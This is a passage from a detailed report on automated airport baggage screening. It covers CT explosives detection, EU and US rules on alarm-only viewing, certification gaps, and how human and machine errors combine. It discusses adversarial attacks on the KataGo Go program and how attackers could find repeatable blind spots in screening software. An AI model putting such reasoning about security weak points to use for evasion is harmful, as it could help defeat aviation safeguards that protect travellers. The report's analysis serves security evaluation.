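A Go attacker can also adjust during the game. KataGo builds the ring itself over dozens of moves, and the attacker responds to each one. A smuggler has to make every choice before the bag goes on the belt, and the software makes no moves for him to exploit. This should make the screening software harder to beat. But a smuggler also has more options, because a bag can hold almost anything in any arrangement, while a Go player can only put a stone on an empty point or pass.

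The finding that applies best to baggage screening is that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a reliable weakness. KataGo trained entirely against a strong opponent that was trying to win, and it still had such a weakness. Most baggage software has had much less exposure to anyone trying to beat it. That is a reason to look for weaknesses in a particular scanner, but it isn't evidence that the scanner has one.

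### Could defenders keep ahead?

The best argument for further automation here is that finding and fixing failures may come to take little enough computing for defenders to stay ahead of attackers. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and the repairs 282, so finding a weakness took about 18 times as much computing as fixing it. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks, and they hope for faster ways of generating them. Wang and colleagues had earlier noted that each percentage point of win rate took more computing against the first repaired KataGo than against the original. They thought that much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computing to be practical.

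Ordinary software is an encouraging precedent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, notes that major operating systems almost certainly still have serious holes, but most attackers can no longer find them. Recent results from language models offer some support too. In *CHASE* (2026), five attack methods kept out of training had an average success score of 0.272 after one round of attack and repair, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three.

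The FAR.AI essay is pessimistic overall. As of March 2023, its authors knew of no machine-learning system that did a non-trivial task and had withstood a well-resourced attack. Their personal judgement was that there is a 35% chance nobody ever solves the problem. Faster methods of finding attacks would also help attackers.

An experiment with robots had results similar to those of the Go experiments. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and defending a humanoid robot. When the defence limited how fast the robot's reported position could change, a later attack fed the robot false reports that stayed below the limit. The defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs against attacks that had stopped the undefended one.

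Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, and no later public study seems to have shown whether those networks are vulnerable.

Defenders don't need to remove every weakness if they can change the system faster than attackers can adapt. That would be hard in Go, because an attacker with a hundred graphics processors could do 293 GPU-days of work in about three days. Airports should have more time, because a smuggler has to experiment with physical objects, while the operator can test as many bags as it likes on its own equipment. But the operator would have to search for attacks again for each new version, and in the nine-round experiment that search used about 95% of the computing.

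## Hold baggage, where machines already clear bags alone

Since the 1990s, some airports have let machines clear hold baggage, the checked bags that travel below the cabin, without a person looking at the images. This may seem reckless, because even KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human, has a weakness that people can exploit. But anyone who thinks a person must check every image has to explain why hold baggage is different or call the practice a mistake.

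The CTX 5000 was an early scanner of this kind, in use at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. If its software found no threat, the machine cleared the bag, as Cormier and Fobes explained in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (1996), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document. An operator decided about a bag only after an alarm. A 2001 law required explosives screening of all checked bags on US flights by the end of 2002. By March 2005, the TSA had made substantial progress in equipping the country's 400 or so airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005).

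Martz and Crawford wrote for the Department of Homeland Security in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (2009) that bags in which the software finds no threat go to the airplane. According to TSA's *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* (2015), these bags are a "significant majority" and leave the screening system directly.

### From X-rays to an alarm

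An explosives detection system (EDS) for hold bags is usually a CT scanner. Its X-ray source and detectors turn around the bag about twice a second and take roughly 500 sets of readings on each turn. Each reading measures how much the beam has weakened along one line through the bag. If the line passes through several materials, the formula given earlier for a single material becomes

−ln(I/I₀) = μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …

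One such total can't show which part of the bag absorbed the beam, but a computer can use totals along many crossing lines to work out μ for each small cube of the bag (a voxel).

The value of μ follows density closely, but it also depends on which elements are present. Some scanners separate the two by measuring at two X-ray energies. At these energies, matter weakens the beam mainly through photoelectric absorption, which rises steeply with atomic number, and Compton scattering, which depends mostly on density. If P and C are the amounts of each in a voxel, then in simplified form

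- μ at low energy = P·p₁ + C·c₁
- μ at high energy = P·p₂ + C·c₂

The factors p and c describe how strongly each process acts at each energy. Both are known in advance, so two measurements are enough to find P and C. Suppose, for illustration, that p falls from 1 at the low energy to 0.3 at the high one, and c falls from 1 to 0.9. An object with readings of 1.5 and 1.05 then has a P of 0.5 and a C of 1, while an object with readings of 1.5 and 1.2 has a P of 0.25 and a C of 1.25. A scanner that used only the low energy couldn't tell them apart, because both would read 1.5. The computer uses P and C to calculate density and effective atomic number.

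The software then groups neighbouring voxels into objects and estimates the mass of each. It raises an alarm if an object's density and atomic number fall within the ranges for a known explosive and its mass is large enough to matter. Manufacturers may add other criteria, which they keep secret.

In 2013 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that CT only estimates a material's properties and compares them with criteria set by the TSA, and cannot itself detect explosives. Because CT does not identify substances chemically, a harmless item with properties similar to an explosive's causes a false alarm. In 2009 many machines at US airports were cruder because they relied on μ from a single energy. Of the three manufacturers that had supplied most of the machines, only Reveal used two energies.

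### Where people come in

The TSA's 2015 standards divide the procedure into levels. Published figures for the share of bags that reach each level are rare, but Laroche described to Airport Improvement (2026) a new system that began operating at Punta Gorda Airport in Florida in February 2026.

| Level | What happens | Share of bags at Punta Gorda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The EDS scans the bag and, if it raises no alarm, the bag goes to the aircraft | All bags that fit; nearly 95% need nothing more |
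| 2 | An officer in another room views the image and decides whether the alarm is genuine | A little over 5% |
| 3 | Officers find the suspicious object, open the bag and test for traces of explosive | Under 1% |
| 4 | Police or bomb disposal specialists take over | No figure |

Officers at Punta Gorda therefore clear at least four in five alarms from the image alone. These figures come from one man, cover one airport, and may not be typical. The TSA treats alarm and clearance rates as sensitive. Even the National Academies committee studying false alarms at the government's request couldn't get hard data for the whole system, only estimates of the overall rate.

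European airports generally use the same order. A machine screens each bag first, an operator checks it if the machine raises an alarm, and the bag gets a closer examination if the operator can't resolve the alarm.

The US procedure treats a bag as unsafe whenever the equipment registers a problem. An officer typically has up to 45 seconds to view an image. If he hasn't decided by the time the bag reaches a fork in the conveyor, the bag goes to level 3. Bags also go there if they are too large for the scanner, if the conveyor system has lost track of them, or if they contain a region that X-rays can't penetrate. Because of that last rule, an attacker who hides something in the crudest way, by blocking the X-rays, triggers a search. The rules don't help when the scanner produces a clear image of a bag but wrongly clears it.

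Nor do the people. An officer who sees only alarms can turn a correct alarm into a miss, but can't turn a miss into an alarm. If the machine flags a share M of real bombs and the people after it correctly uphold a share O of those alarms, then

share of bombs stopped = M × O.

If a machine flags 95% of bombs and officers uphold 90% of those true alarms, together they stop 85.5% of bombs. The officers are there to weed out false alarms, but they also dismiss some real ones. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) found that equipment and operator together sometimes performed well below the equipment alone. It criticized the FAA's practice of certifying only the equipment, and in 2009 the tests still did not include the officers.

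### Why nobody looks at the rest

The clearest stated reason is in the 1999 report, where the Council approved of giving the visual search to machines because human search is "uniformly unreliable". The Council advised the FAA and wasn't a regulator, but its reasoning fits the experiments on rare targets.

Cost is the other reason on record. Another National Academies report explains that airports have rarely searched bags by hand because it is slow and expensive, and the TSA has estimated that each percentage point on the false alarm rate costs the government millions of dollars a year. It is tempting to go further and say that people could never cope with the volume. The TSA's own planning figures suggest otherwise. They allow 20 seconds on average to resolve an alarm on screen, and several of the machines listed in 2015 handle 674 bags an hour. Viewing every image at that speed would take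 nearly four officers per machine, against about a fifth of one officer's time if 5% of bags raise alarms. That is expensive but possible, and airports have long paid people to look at cabin bags. (An officer who had to search a whole image with nothing marked on it might need longer.)

Other reasons have to be inferred from how regulators set up the task. Machines that screen hold bags only have to find explosives. Nobody can reach a suitcase in the hold during the flight, so a knife inside it is harmless until the passenger collects it. The software therefore doesn't have to learn most of the shapes that software for cabin bags does. Missing a bomb is still just as serious, since it can go off in the hold without anyone touching it.

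The narrower task also lets software look for what a threat is made of rather than its shape. Explosives can take almost any shape, so US guidelines prohibit using a threat's shape to detect it, according to *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications*. Software may still use very general features, such as the mass and thickness used by Paglieroni, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) in *ALERT AATR Final Report*. As Kak's argument for physical measurement implies, rearranging an explosive doesn't change its material, though it can affect how accurately the scanner measures it. This is the best technical reason to trust machines more with hold bags than at the checkpoint.

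Keeping the detection thresholds secret probably helps too. Harmless trips like those that could expose CAPPS would reveal almost nothing about the thresholds, since a passenger doesn't find out whether his suitcase raised an alarm. But an attacker with his own scanner wouldn't need to know them, because he could see which objects set off the alarm.

### What certification covers

The US certification test comes closer to a worst-case standard than one might expect. Martz and Crawford describe three requirements, with the actual values withheld:

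- the detection rate for each category of explosive must exceed x
- the average over all categories must exceed y, which is higher than x
- the false alarm rate must stay below z

The first requirement stops a manufacturer from offsetting a very poor result on one explosive with excellent results on the others. An average alone, like those software providers reported to CASRA, does not prevent this.

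But the floor applies to categories of explosive, and the detection rate within each category is still an average over the test bags. Suppose x were 85%. A packing method used in a tenth of a category's test bags could escape detection every time, and the machine would still pass if it caught about 95% of the rest. TSA's requirements go further on paper. Detection must not depend on the explosive's shape, position or orientation, or on how the bomb is assembled. Further tests are meant to find arrangements that escape detection, though Martz and Crawford call the pass criteria for these tests subjective.

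The test bags also differ from real luggage. Because the laboratory reuses the same sets to give every manufacturer the same test, the bags cannot contain anything fragile, perishable or valuable. Martz and Crawford add that, fifteen years after the first deployments, the committee whose work they were summarising had heard no evidence that detection rates in the field match those in certification. Covert tests of checked baggage in 2014 found both human and technical weaknesses, which suggests that the rates do not match.

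### Answered, or accepted as a risk?

The arrangement looks sound against an amateur, but under the four conditions set out at the start of the report, the case for it is more mixed against an informed attacker.

The machines have weak spots, at least in the sense that they aren't set to detect everything. The 2013 committee wrote that the scanners in use were tuned to detect only certain explosives, and that reducing false alarms would make it possible to add more. Failure to detect a material outside the criteria is predictable, and it differs from a failure caused by a confusing arrangement of objects because repacking the bag doesn't change the result.

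Such a failure would also repeat, because all the certified machines in a country have to meet the same specification. An explosive that the specification omits may get past every brand, so buying from several suppliers protects less against this than against a flaw in one company's software.

Finding the gap is much harder, because testing real explosives at an airport means handing over a bag with the attacker's name on the tag. He would otherwise need access to a scanner or the secret criteria, or a good guess. This difficulty gives the hold system most of its strength against informed attackers, provided that its scanners aren't also sold on eBay.

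The last condition is that people would have caught what the machine missed. They might, because the machine looks for a quantity of suspicious material, while a person could notice a detonator, a battery and wires in an odd arrangement. The 1996 test plan had the software search for explosives and the operator judge whether an object resembled a bomb. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody makes that judgment about the bags the software clears. The loss depends on how often a bored officer would spot a bomb among thousands of harmless suitcases, and the rare-target experiments suggest that it might not be often.

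Regulators have thus made the attack harder without ruling it out. The National Research Council had warned them in *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993) that a sophisticated terrorist can adjust faster than the security system opposing him. The same report predicted that automation would shrink the human role but not eliminate it, since clearing alarms would still take judgment. That reasoning doesn't require people to check the bags without alarms as well, and in practice they don't. I would call that an accepted risk, and quite possibly a reasonable one, given what four officers per machine could do elsewhere.

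### Scanning the same bag again

One proposed improvement shows how easily a better average can go with a worse worst case. The National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013) considered scanning each bag N times and sending it for inspection if at least q of the scans raised an alarm. If each scan independently flags the bag with probability d, the chance of an inspection is

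Σ C(N, k) dᵏ(1 − d)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from q to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways of choosing k scans out of N. The committee assumed that a single scan flags 90% of threats and 20% of harmless bags. With three alarms required out of five scans, detection rises to 99.1% and false alarms fall to 5.8%, so both errors improve at once.

In the invented example, the machine flags the special packing only 10% of the time. Under the same rule, the chance that a bag packed this way is inspected drops to 0.9%. Requiring a majority of alarms makes the machine's usual result for a bag even more likely, which helps only when that result is correct. Inspecting a bag after any one alarm in five would raise the chance of inspection for the special packing to 41%, but it would also flag 67% of harmless luggage.

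Even the 41% figure assumes that the scans are independent. The committee thought this was reasonable because bags would shift enough on the belt between scans, and it limited its claim to threats that CT can detect. If a material lies outside the criteria, all five scans will miss it for the same reason.

### The new system at Maastricht

On 1 July 2026 Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands began using a Smiths Detection hold scanner that combines dual-energy CT with what Passenger Terminal Today (2026) calls "self-learning algorithms". The magazine describes it as the first AI-driven hold screening system in operational use. It is not the first if AI includes any software that clears bags by itself, since the CTX 5000 did so 30 years earlier. Fons Latour, a director at the airport, claimed only that Maastricht was the first to introduce this particular system.

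The new part is an AI layer that, according to International Airport Review, sits on top of the scanner and its basic algorithms and can learn to detect new materials, packing methods and ways of concealing things without any change to the hardware. The scanner and basic algorithms have certification from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which tests security equipment for European governments. The AI layer uses technology called iCMORE, a name that Smiths Detection also gives to its separately certified software for cabin bags. The airport and the manufacturer claim better detection and fewer false alarms, but they have published neither error rates nor the share of images that staff view with these claims.

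Whether the layer makes failures harder to predict depends first on how it is combined with the certified algorithms. Suppose the certified algorithms miss a threat packed in a certain way 90% of the time, the new layer misses it 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either can raise an alarm, the threat gets through 18% of the time. If the layer can cancel alarms, so that both must detect the threat for an alarm to stand, the threat gets through 92% of the time. The promised reduction in false alarms could come from a layer that cancels some of them, but it could equally come from sharper images.

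Retraining should hinder an attacker who has practised on an older version, because his tricks might no longer work and he would need the current software as well as a scanner to test them. However, the Go programs remained beatable after many rounds of retraining. A layer that learns packing methods also has to learn appearances, which might make it vulnerable to adversarial objects, though nobody seems to have shown that such objects work against this kind of CT system.

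Certification could slow the updates. Paglieroni and colleagues explain that in the United States, changing the list of target materials means recertifying the hardware and software, which takes too long for the system to adapt quickly. Their proposal avoids retraining. Officials would certify the software once and afterwards supply only a new list of materials, with the range of X-ray absorption for each and limits on mass and thickness. The software scores every object in the bag against the list. An inspector could read the list and see what was missing, which is hardly possible with a neural network's weights. The prototype wasn't ready for airports. It took 15 to 30 seconds to process one plastic bin on a single processor core, and the researchers set its decision threshold by hand.

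Neither Maastricht nor Smiths has said publicly whether each retrained version needs a new certificate. If it does, the layer may adapt more slowly than the announcements imply; otherwise, the airport could be running software that no independent laboratory has tested for weak spots.

Daily traffic would give the layer plenty of examples of false alarms that staff had resolved, and training on those would teach it to raise fewer alarms. But daily traffic would supply almost no examples of missed bombs, because nobody opens a bag that has raised no alarm. Those examples would have to come from laboratories and covert tests, where people deliberately try to get bombs past the machine.

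## Detection software for cabin baggage and the rules on human viewing

Passengers can reach their cabin bags during a flight but not their checked bags, so checkpoints have to find weapons such as knives as well as explosives. Until recently, this meant that a screener looked at every image. Software that detects prohibited items can now do part of this work, and European law lets airports use it on some machines instead of routine human viewing. Published evidence doesn't establish that the currently approved products make fewer errors than people, although those who argue for using them this way usually assume it.

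### Recognising weapons by shape

An explosives detection system (EDS) does not detect most weapons because their density and atomic number fall outside the ranges it is set to find. EASA's *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, a 2024 study by CASRA researchers for the EU's aviation safety agency, gives a typical density range for such a system of 0.7 to 2.0 grams per cubic centimetre and an effective atomic number for explosives of roughly 6 to 9. Steel has a density of nearly 8 grams per cubic centimetre, and iron, its main component, has an atomic number of 26. If the ranges were wide enough to include steel, the machine would raise an alarm on keys and belt buckles.

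Prohibited-items software identifies objects by their shape. Smiths Detection's product page *APIDS* lists firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades, blasting caps, ammunition and blunt objects. Several manufacturers told CASRA that their software also finds plastic or 3D-printed guns. The software usually draws a coloured box around the object on the officer's screen. It detects only the categories it was trained on, although a few manufacturers said they also offered anomaly detection, which flags whatever looks unusual.

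The two systems mostly cover different threats. A bomb may have to get past both, because its explosive can set off the EDS and its blasting cap can set off the software, but a knife only has to get past the software. Under alarm-only viewing, neither the EDS nor a person makes up for a weakness in how the software recognises knives, so for weapons the argument from weak spots applies to a single program.

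CT scanners largely remove the problem of overlapping objects, but the EASA study notes that their images are often noisy, show streaks around metal and have a lower resolution than older flat images. The lower resolution matters most for thin objects. A blade half as thick as a voxel fills at most half of it, so the scanner records about half the density of steel there, and the blade's edge blurs into its surroundings. Rapiscan, a manufacturer in the CASRA survey, said that small-bladed weapons could be much harder to detect than guns.

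### What manufacturers claimed in 2023

The detection rates that manufacturers gave CASRA in August 2023, mostly above 80% on their own test sets, are now mainly of historical interest. In the public table, only two of the ten companies gave rates as numbers. Nuctech claimed 85% to 98% for all objects, and Rapiscan claimed at least 90% for guns and blunt objects, 85% for grenades and 80% for knives. Smiths Detection described its rate as high and "at least comparable to human operators". Smiths and Rapiscan didn't update their answers for the 2023 edition, so theirs date from the first survey, in 2021.

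Rapiscan's figure for knives means the software could miss up to one in five. Because the figure is an average, it doesn't show whether the misses are random or always involve the same kinds of knives and ways of packing them.

CASRA also asked companies what made detection harder. Five named difficulties such as awkward orientations, overlapping objects or small blades, and three gave no public answer. SeeTrue said there were no difficulties, and Smiths said the matter was under investigation. These are the two companies whose software has since passed Europe's common tests. SeeTrue's answer is hard to believe because its competitors so often mentioned such problems, and Smiths' answer is about five years old.

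How manufacturers measured their rates is another reason for caution. Some used thousands of images of real bags, while others added synthetic images. CASRA warns that merging a weapon into the image of a harmless bag can leave traces, which software trained on such images might learn to detect instead of the weapons. If the test images were made the same way, the software would score better on them than on real weapons.

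### Is the software more accurate than screeners?

Smiths' claim is the closest of these to the premise that machines make fewer errors, but the company said only that the software was at least as good as screeners at detection. It also told CASRA that the software's false alarm rate was below 10%, but gave no rate for screeners.

Independent laboratories have tested some of the software since then. They publish only that a product has passed, meaning that its errors are below limits that aren't public. A regulator could have set those limits above or below an average screener's performance. The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA), which runs passenger screening in Canada, has collected data on one product at Toronto's main airport to assess its detection and false alarms. CATSA's *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026) says that staff are still reviewing the data and gives no results.

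Shared test images would make it easier for outsiders to compare products. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security released a set of synthetic X-ray images that developers can request, but it contains only 250 images, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. Even if every image contained a weapon and a program found them all, the program's true miss rate on such images could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A kind of packing that made up 1% of the set would appear in only two or three images.

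A fair test would give software and screeners the same images and report false alarms as well as misses, which can change the result considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software finds 90% of knives and flags 5% of harmless bags, while the screeners find 80% and flag 2%. The software seems to be ahead by ten percentage points, but the screeners would find more knives if they accepted as many false alarms. Let z convert a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Let s be how much more the evidence varies across bags with a prohibited item than across harmless ones. Then

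rise in z(hit rate) = rise in z(false alarm rate) ÷ s.

If screeners' false alarm rate rose from 2% to 5%, they would find 85% or 86% of the knives, and the software's lead would shrink to four or five points. The change raises the z of the false alarm rate by 0.41, and the z of the hit rate would rise by 0.41 divided by s. Sterchi and colleagues put s for human screeners at between 1.7 and 2, so the z of the hit rate would go from 0.84 to between 1.05 and 1.08.

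None of the approvals described below comes with a published comparison of this kind. Regulators may have one, and the software may well be better than human screeners, particularly late in a long shift. But passengers and members of parliament can't learn from the vendors' figures or the regulators' lists how the approved products compare with the people they would replace.

### What EU law allows

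The European Commission's 2023 regulation has applied since 1 April of that year. Its rules for cabin bags depend on the equipment:

| Equipment | Who or what examines each image | How staff must resolve an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | A screener | No automatic explosives alarm to resolve |
| EDS without prohibited-items software | A screener | Screen the bag again by another method; on machines installed before 1 July 2023, this is necessary only if the object's identity is unclear |
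| EDS with prohibited-items software | A screener or the software | Explosives alarm: screen the bag again by another method. Prohibited-items alarm: resolve it to the screener's satisfaction |

An airport can't use prohibited-items software to avoid human viewing on a plain X-ray machine. The regulation includes no reason for this, but the obvious one is that a plain X-ray machine doesn't detect explosives automatically. If the officer stopped looking at the images, the software would be the only check for bombs, which have no typical shape.

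On an older machine without the software, an officer can look at an explosives alarm, decide that the object is harmless and let the bag go. Once the airport adds the software, the regulation requires staff to screen the bag again with a different method, such as a hand search or a test for traces of explosive. In the formula from hold baggage, where the share of bombs stopped is M × O, this should increase O, the share of correct alarms that staff uphold. It doesn't affect M, the share of bombs that the machine flags.

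Besides looking for weapons, officers who view every image may notice when a passenger has forgotten to take out a laptop. This matters because explosives detection systems for cabin bags that meet the EU's standards C1 and C2, or the variants C1+ and C2+, work properly only if passengers take out laptops and liquids, though the details differ between standards. If software clears bags by itself, the airport needs another way to make sure that passengers have followed the rule. Some manufacturers told CASRA that they had one or were planning one. Machines that meet standard C3 don't need this check because passengers can leave everything in the bag.

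The public text doesn't require officers to look at any of the images that the software has cleared. The unpublished rules may require them to check a sample, which would be one of the few ways to notice that people had begun to exploit a weakness in the software.

The same methods apply to the belongings of airport staff, who go through screening far more often than most passengers. Harmless objects that resemble weapons sometimes raise alarms, and the owner can see officers pull the bag aside. An employee or a regular traveller could therefore learn a little about the software without carrying anything banned, but these false alarms wouldn't show which knives it misses.

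### Three standards that the public can't read

The regulation lists three standards for prohibited-items software without describing how they differ. The details are in Commission Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005, which the Commission hasn't published.

Both products that have passed Europe's common tests meet Standard 1, which is probably the least demanding of the three standards for prohibited-items software. The public text doesn't confirm this, but in some other categories of equipment a higher number seems to mean a stricter standard. Explosive vapour detectors, for instance, need at least standard 1 for hold baggage and at least standard 3 for cabin baggage.

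The details of US detection standards are also secret, but their structure is public. According to GAO, each standard names the items that the equipment must detect and sets a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. If the European standards work similarly, it matters how finely they divide the items. As with the US test for hold scanners, software could meet even a separate minimum for knives while nearly always missing knives packed in a particular way.

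The public text of the regulation requires only that the software be able to detect prohibited items and raise an alarm. It requires more of explosives detection systems, which must detect explosives whatever their shape, position or orientation, and raise an alarm on any object that prevents them from doing so. The public text has no equivalent rules for prohibited-items software, even though orientation is one of the difficulties that manufacturers mentioned most often. The unpublished decision may well cover orientation. According to CASRA, many products do raise an alarm on areas too dense to see through.

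### Approval, installation and the end of routine viewing

News reports often treat an approval as if people had already stopped looking at the images. But an airport can install approved software merely to help its officers, and the law doesn't oblige it to stop human viewing. The position by late summer 2026 was roughly as follows:

| Software | Approval | Installation | End of routine viewing |
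|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths Detection in Europe | Dutch and German approvals; passed the common European tests in April 2026 | Software in use on more than 50 Smiths scanners at Frankfurt | Allowed, but not confirmed |
| SeeTrue in Europe | Dutch approval; passed the common European tests in January 2026 | Unclear | Allowed, but not confirmed |
| SeeTrue in the United States | TSA certification, according to the company | Some lanes for low-risk travellers | A demonstration at Nashville |
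| Products under evaluation in Canada | Under discussion | Data collection at Toronto | Tests away from airports |

Smiths received its first approval for the software in the Netherlands. *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm* (Bielby, 2024) reports that the Dutch research organisation TNO tested the software before the national security coordinator approved it. Germany's Federal Police approved it a year later. *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints* (Dharma, 2025) explains that the police's technology centre evaluated it against the EU's Standard 1 and some additional national requirements.

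In April 2026 Passenger Terminal Today reported that ECAC had certified the software for alarm-only screening on the company's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. ECAC's equipment list of 28 July (ECAC, 2026) includes that combination of software and scanner as meeting Standard 1, with a date of 10 April, but doesn't mention alarm-only viewing. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* also states that an evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification"; national authorities give the approval.

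ECAC's evaluation nevertheless has legal consequences. New screening software in the EU needs an EU Stamp marking, or at least a pending one, and the Commission automatically treats equipment that passes the evaluation as eligible for the marking. The regulation then allows alarm-only viewing. Smiths accurately says in its announcement that the certification "clears the way" for alarm-only screening.

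The only other product on ECAC's list is SeeTrue's software for a CT scanner that Analogic and Rapiscan sell under different names. According to Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software*, the Dutch authorities also approved the software for Analogic's version of the scanner after tests at TNO.

Frankfurt is the clearest example of large-scale installation. Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reported in January 2026 that the airport's operator, Fraport, was using the software in every terminal, on more than 50 CT scanners. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes it as an aid to officers, who evaluate the X-ray images and decide what to do about the objects it finds. Neither source reports that officers have stopped viewing images without alarms, so the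 installation is not evidence that the software has replaced routine viewing.

In the United States, the evidence comes mainly from the supplier. In July SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software was the first of its kind to receive TSA certification for use with the Analogic scanner. The announcement quotes the company's chief executive but nobody from the TSA. SeeTrue also said that the software was running in some PreCheck lanes at Indianapolis and at airports serving World Cup cities, and that it sent its results to the officer's screen. So an officer could still have been viewing every image.

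SeeTrue (2026) announced separately in June that the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security had used alarm-only viewing in a field assessment at Nashville airport, following laboratory tests and a demonstration in Las Vegas. The TSA calls this procedure "image on alarm only". The company gave no error rates and didn't say whether officers had also looked at the cleared images as a precaution. Airport Improvement reported that officers still had to review every CT image in an earlier two-week TSA study of software from another supplier, Leidos. The Nashville assessment suggests that US authorities are seriously considering changing that rule, but it doesn't establish that they have done so.

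The information on Canada comes from its screening authority, CATSA, rather than a manufacturer. In June CATSA was testing one product for CT scanners in alarm-only mode at its own facility and hoped to arrange an airport trial. It had begun formal talks with the transport ministry about what the software would have to detect and how the ministry would approve it. CATSA expects alarm-only viewing to focus officers' attention on the images most likely to contain a threat, though this should help only with bags that the software flags.

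### Does certification include attackers who adapt?

ECAC's public description of its tests emphasises objective, standardised evaluation, with common methods across the participating laboratories. This suits a pass mark, since a product shouldn't fail in one country and pass in another because one tester was more inventive. But an attacker may study a product and change methods to defeat it, and the description doesn't mention testers who do the same.

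The test methods are confidential and may include such attempts, as might Germany's additional requirements. The Commission recognised the general concern in a policy document quoted in the EASA study, writing that allowing automated detection requires "ensuring that new vulnerabilities are not introduced", or having authorities deal with them more efficiently. The quoted passage gives no method for checking this. A laboratory could still use the standard test to decide whether a machine passes, then give a separate team a few weeks with the machine to look for a repeatable failure, much as the researchers did with KataGo.

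Testing software on recorded images instead of real bags could make certification cheaper. CASRA thought this would be an advantage because laboratories could evaluate updates faster and use far more images. But a tester can't repack a recorded bag after seeing what the software missed, so an adaptive test would still need real objects and a scanner, or a simulation good enough to replace them.

Passing a laboratory test also doesn't guarantee the same performance at the airport. In 2019 GAO called on the TSA to make sure equipment continued to meet its detection requirements after installation. Some manufacturers in the CASRA survey were confident enough in their software that they didn't run specific tests at the airport after installing it.

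Certification applies to an exact configuration. ECAC's list gives the software version, scanner models and even tray part numbers. ECAC can endorse a change that doesn't affect detection, as it did for Smiths in May. Retraining the software to remove a weak spot is meant to affect detection, so it would presumably need a new evaluation. The list doesn't give the length of an evaluation.

Manufacturers told CASRA that they didn't intend to let the software learn while in use. This is sensible because if one bag in 1,000 contained a prohibited item, a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, and the software might learn never to raise one. But without learning in use, the software stays the same between updates, which is the condition Goodfellow called a sitting duck.

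An airport that discovers a weak spot in the software may therefore have to wait for the manufacturer to retrain it and for the authorities to evaluate the result. In the meantime, the airport can go back to having screeners view every image, which the regulation always permits, but only if it still employs enough screeners and they have stayed in practice.

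## Human and machine on the same bag: what the experiments found

An airport can have both detection software and human screeners check every bag, but it needs a rule for when they disagree. Staff could search any bag that either one flags, so an attacker would have to get past both. They could instead search a bag only when a screener confirms the software's alarm, but then an attacker would have to get past only one.

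### The arithmetic of the two rules

Let m be the machine's miss rate for one kind of packing, and h the screener's. If their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is

- m × h if either can stop the bag
- 1 − (1 − m)(1 − h) if both must object

Applied to the invented example from the start of the report, the two rules give these results:

| Invented miss rates | Ordinary packing | Special packing | Average on the test set | Informed attacker's success |
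|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 2% | 90% | 2.9% | 90% |
| Human alone | 30% | 20% | 29.9% | 30% |
| Either can stop the bag | 0.6% | 18% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Both must object | 31.4% | 92% | 32.0% | 92% |

The first rule does better than the machine or the human alone in every column, and the second does worse than both. The ranking would be the same at other miss rates, because letting either one flag a bag can only add detections, while requiring both to flag it can only remove them. Hold baggage is screened under the second rule.

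The second rule produces fewer false alarms. Suppose the machine and the screener each flag 5% of harmless bags, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 harmless bags, staff would search about 98 under the first rule and two or three under the second. Those searches slow the queue. Sterchi (2019) simulated checkpoints in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* and found that throughput fell as the machine's false alarm rate rose.

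Part of the first rule's advantage comes from flagging more bags, so a fair comparison should hold the number of searches constant. An airport could keep total false alarms at 5% by raising the threshold for both checks, so that each flags about 2.5% of harmless bags. The screener would then miss about 25% of special packings instead of 20%, by the formula used earlier to compare screeners with software. Even if the machine missed every special packing, an attacker who used one would succeed only 25% of the time, compared with 30% against a screener working alone. He would succeed less often with ordinary packing, unless the higher threshold had made the machine very poor at detecting it. In this example, using two checks still helps when total false alarms are held constant.

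### Errors that go together

All these figures assume that the machine and the screener err independently. They may not, because some bags are hard for both. If the screener in the example also missed 90% of special packings, the two together would miss 81% of them under the first rule, and their average miss rate would be 1.4%. A tester who measured the machine and the screener separately and multiplied their average miss rates would get 0.9%, and couldn't tell from that figure that the two together miss 81% of special packings.

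The screener may also look less carefully when the machine raises no alarm, taking this as a sign that the bag is harmless. Suppose this makes the screener miss half the special packings instead of a fifth. The combined miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. An informed attacker would do better against this pair than against the screener alone, who lets him through 30% of the time. Adding the machine helps the attacker if the lack of an alarm makes the screener miss more than a third of the special packings.

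Psychologists use "compliance" to mean accepting a machine's alarms and "reliance" to mean accepting its silence. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reviews research finding that people overlook a machine's misses mainly when its hit rate is high, because misses are then rare. A low miss rate can therefore make screeners less likely to catch the few threats the machine misses.

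### When the screener has the last word

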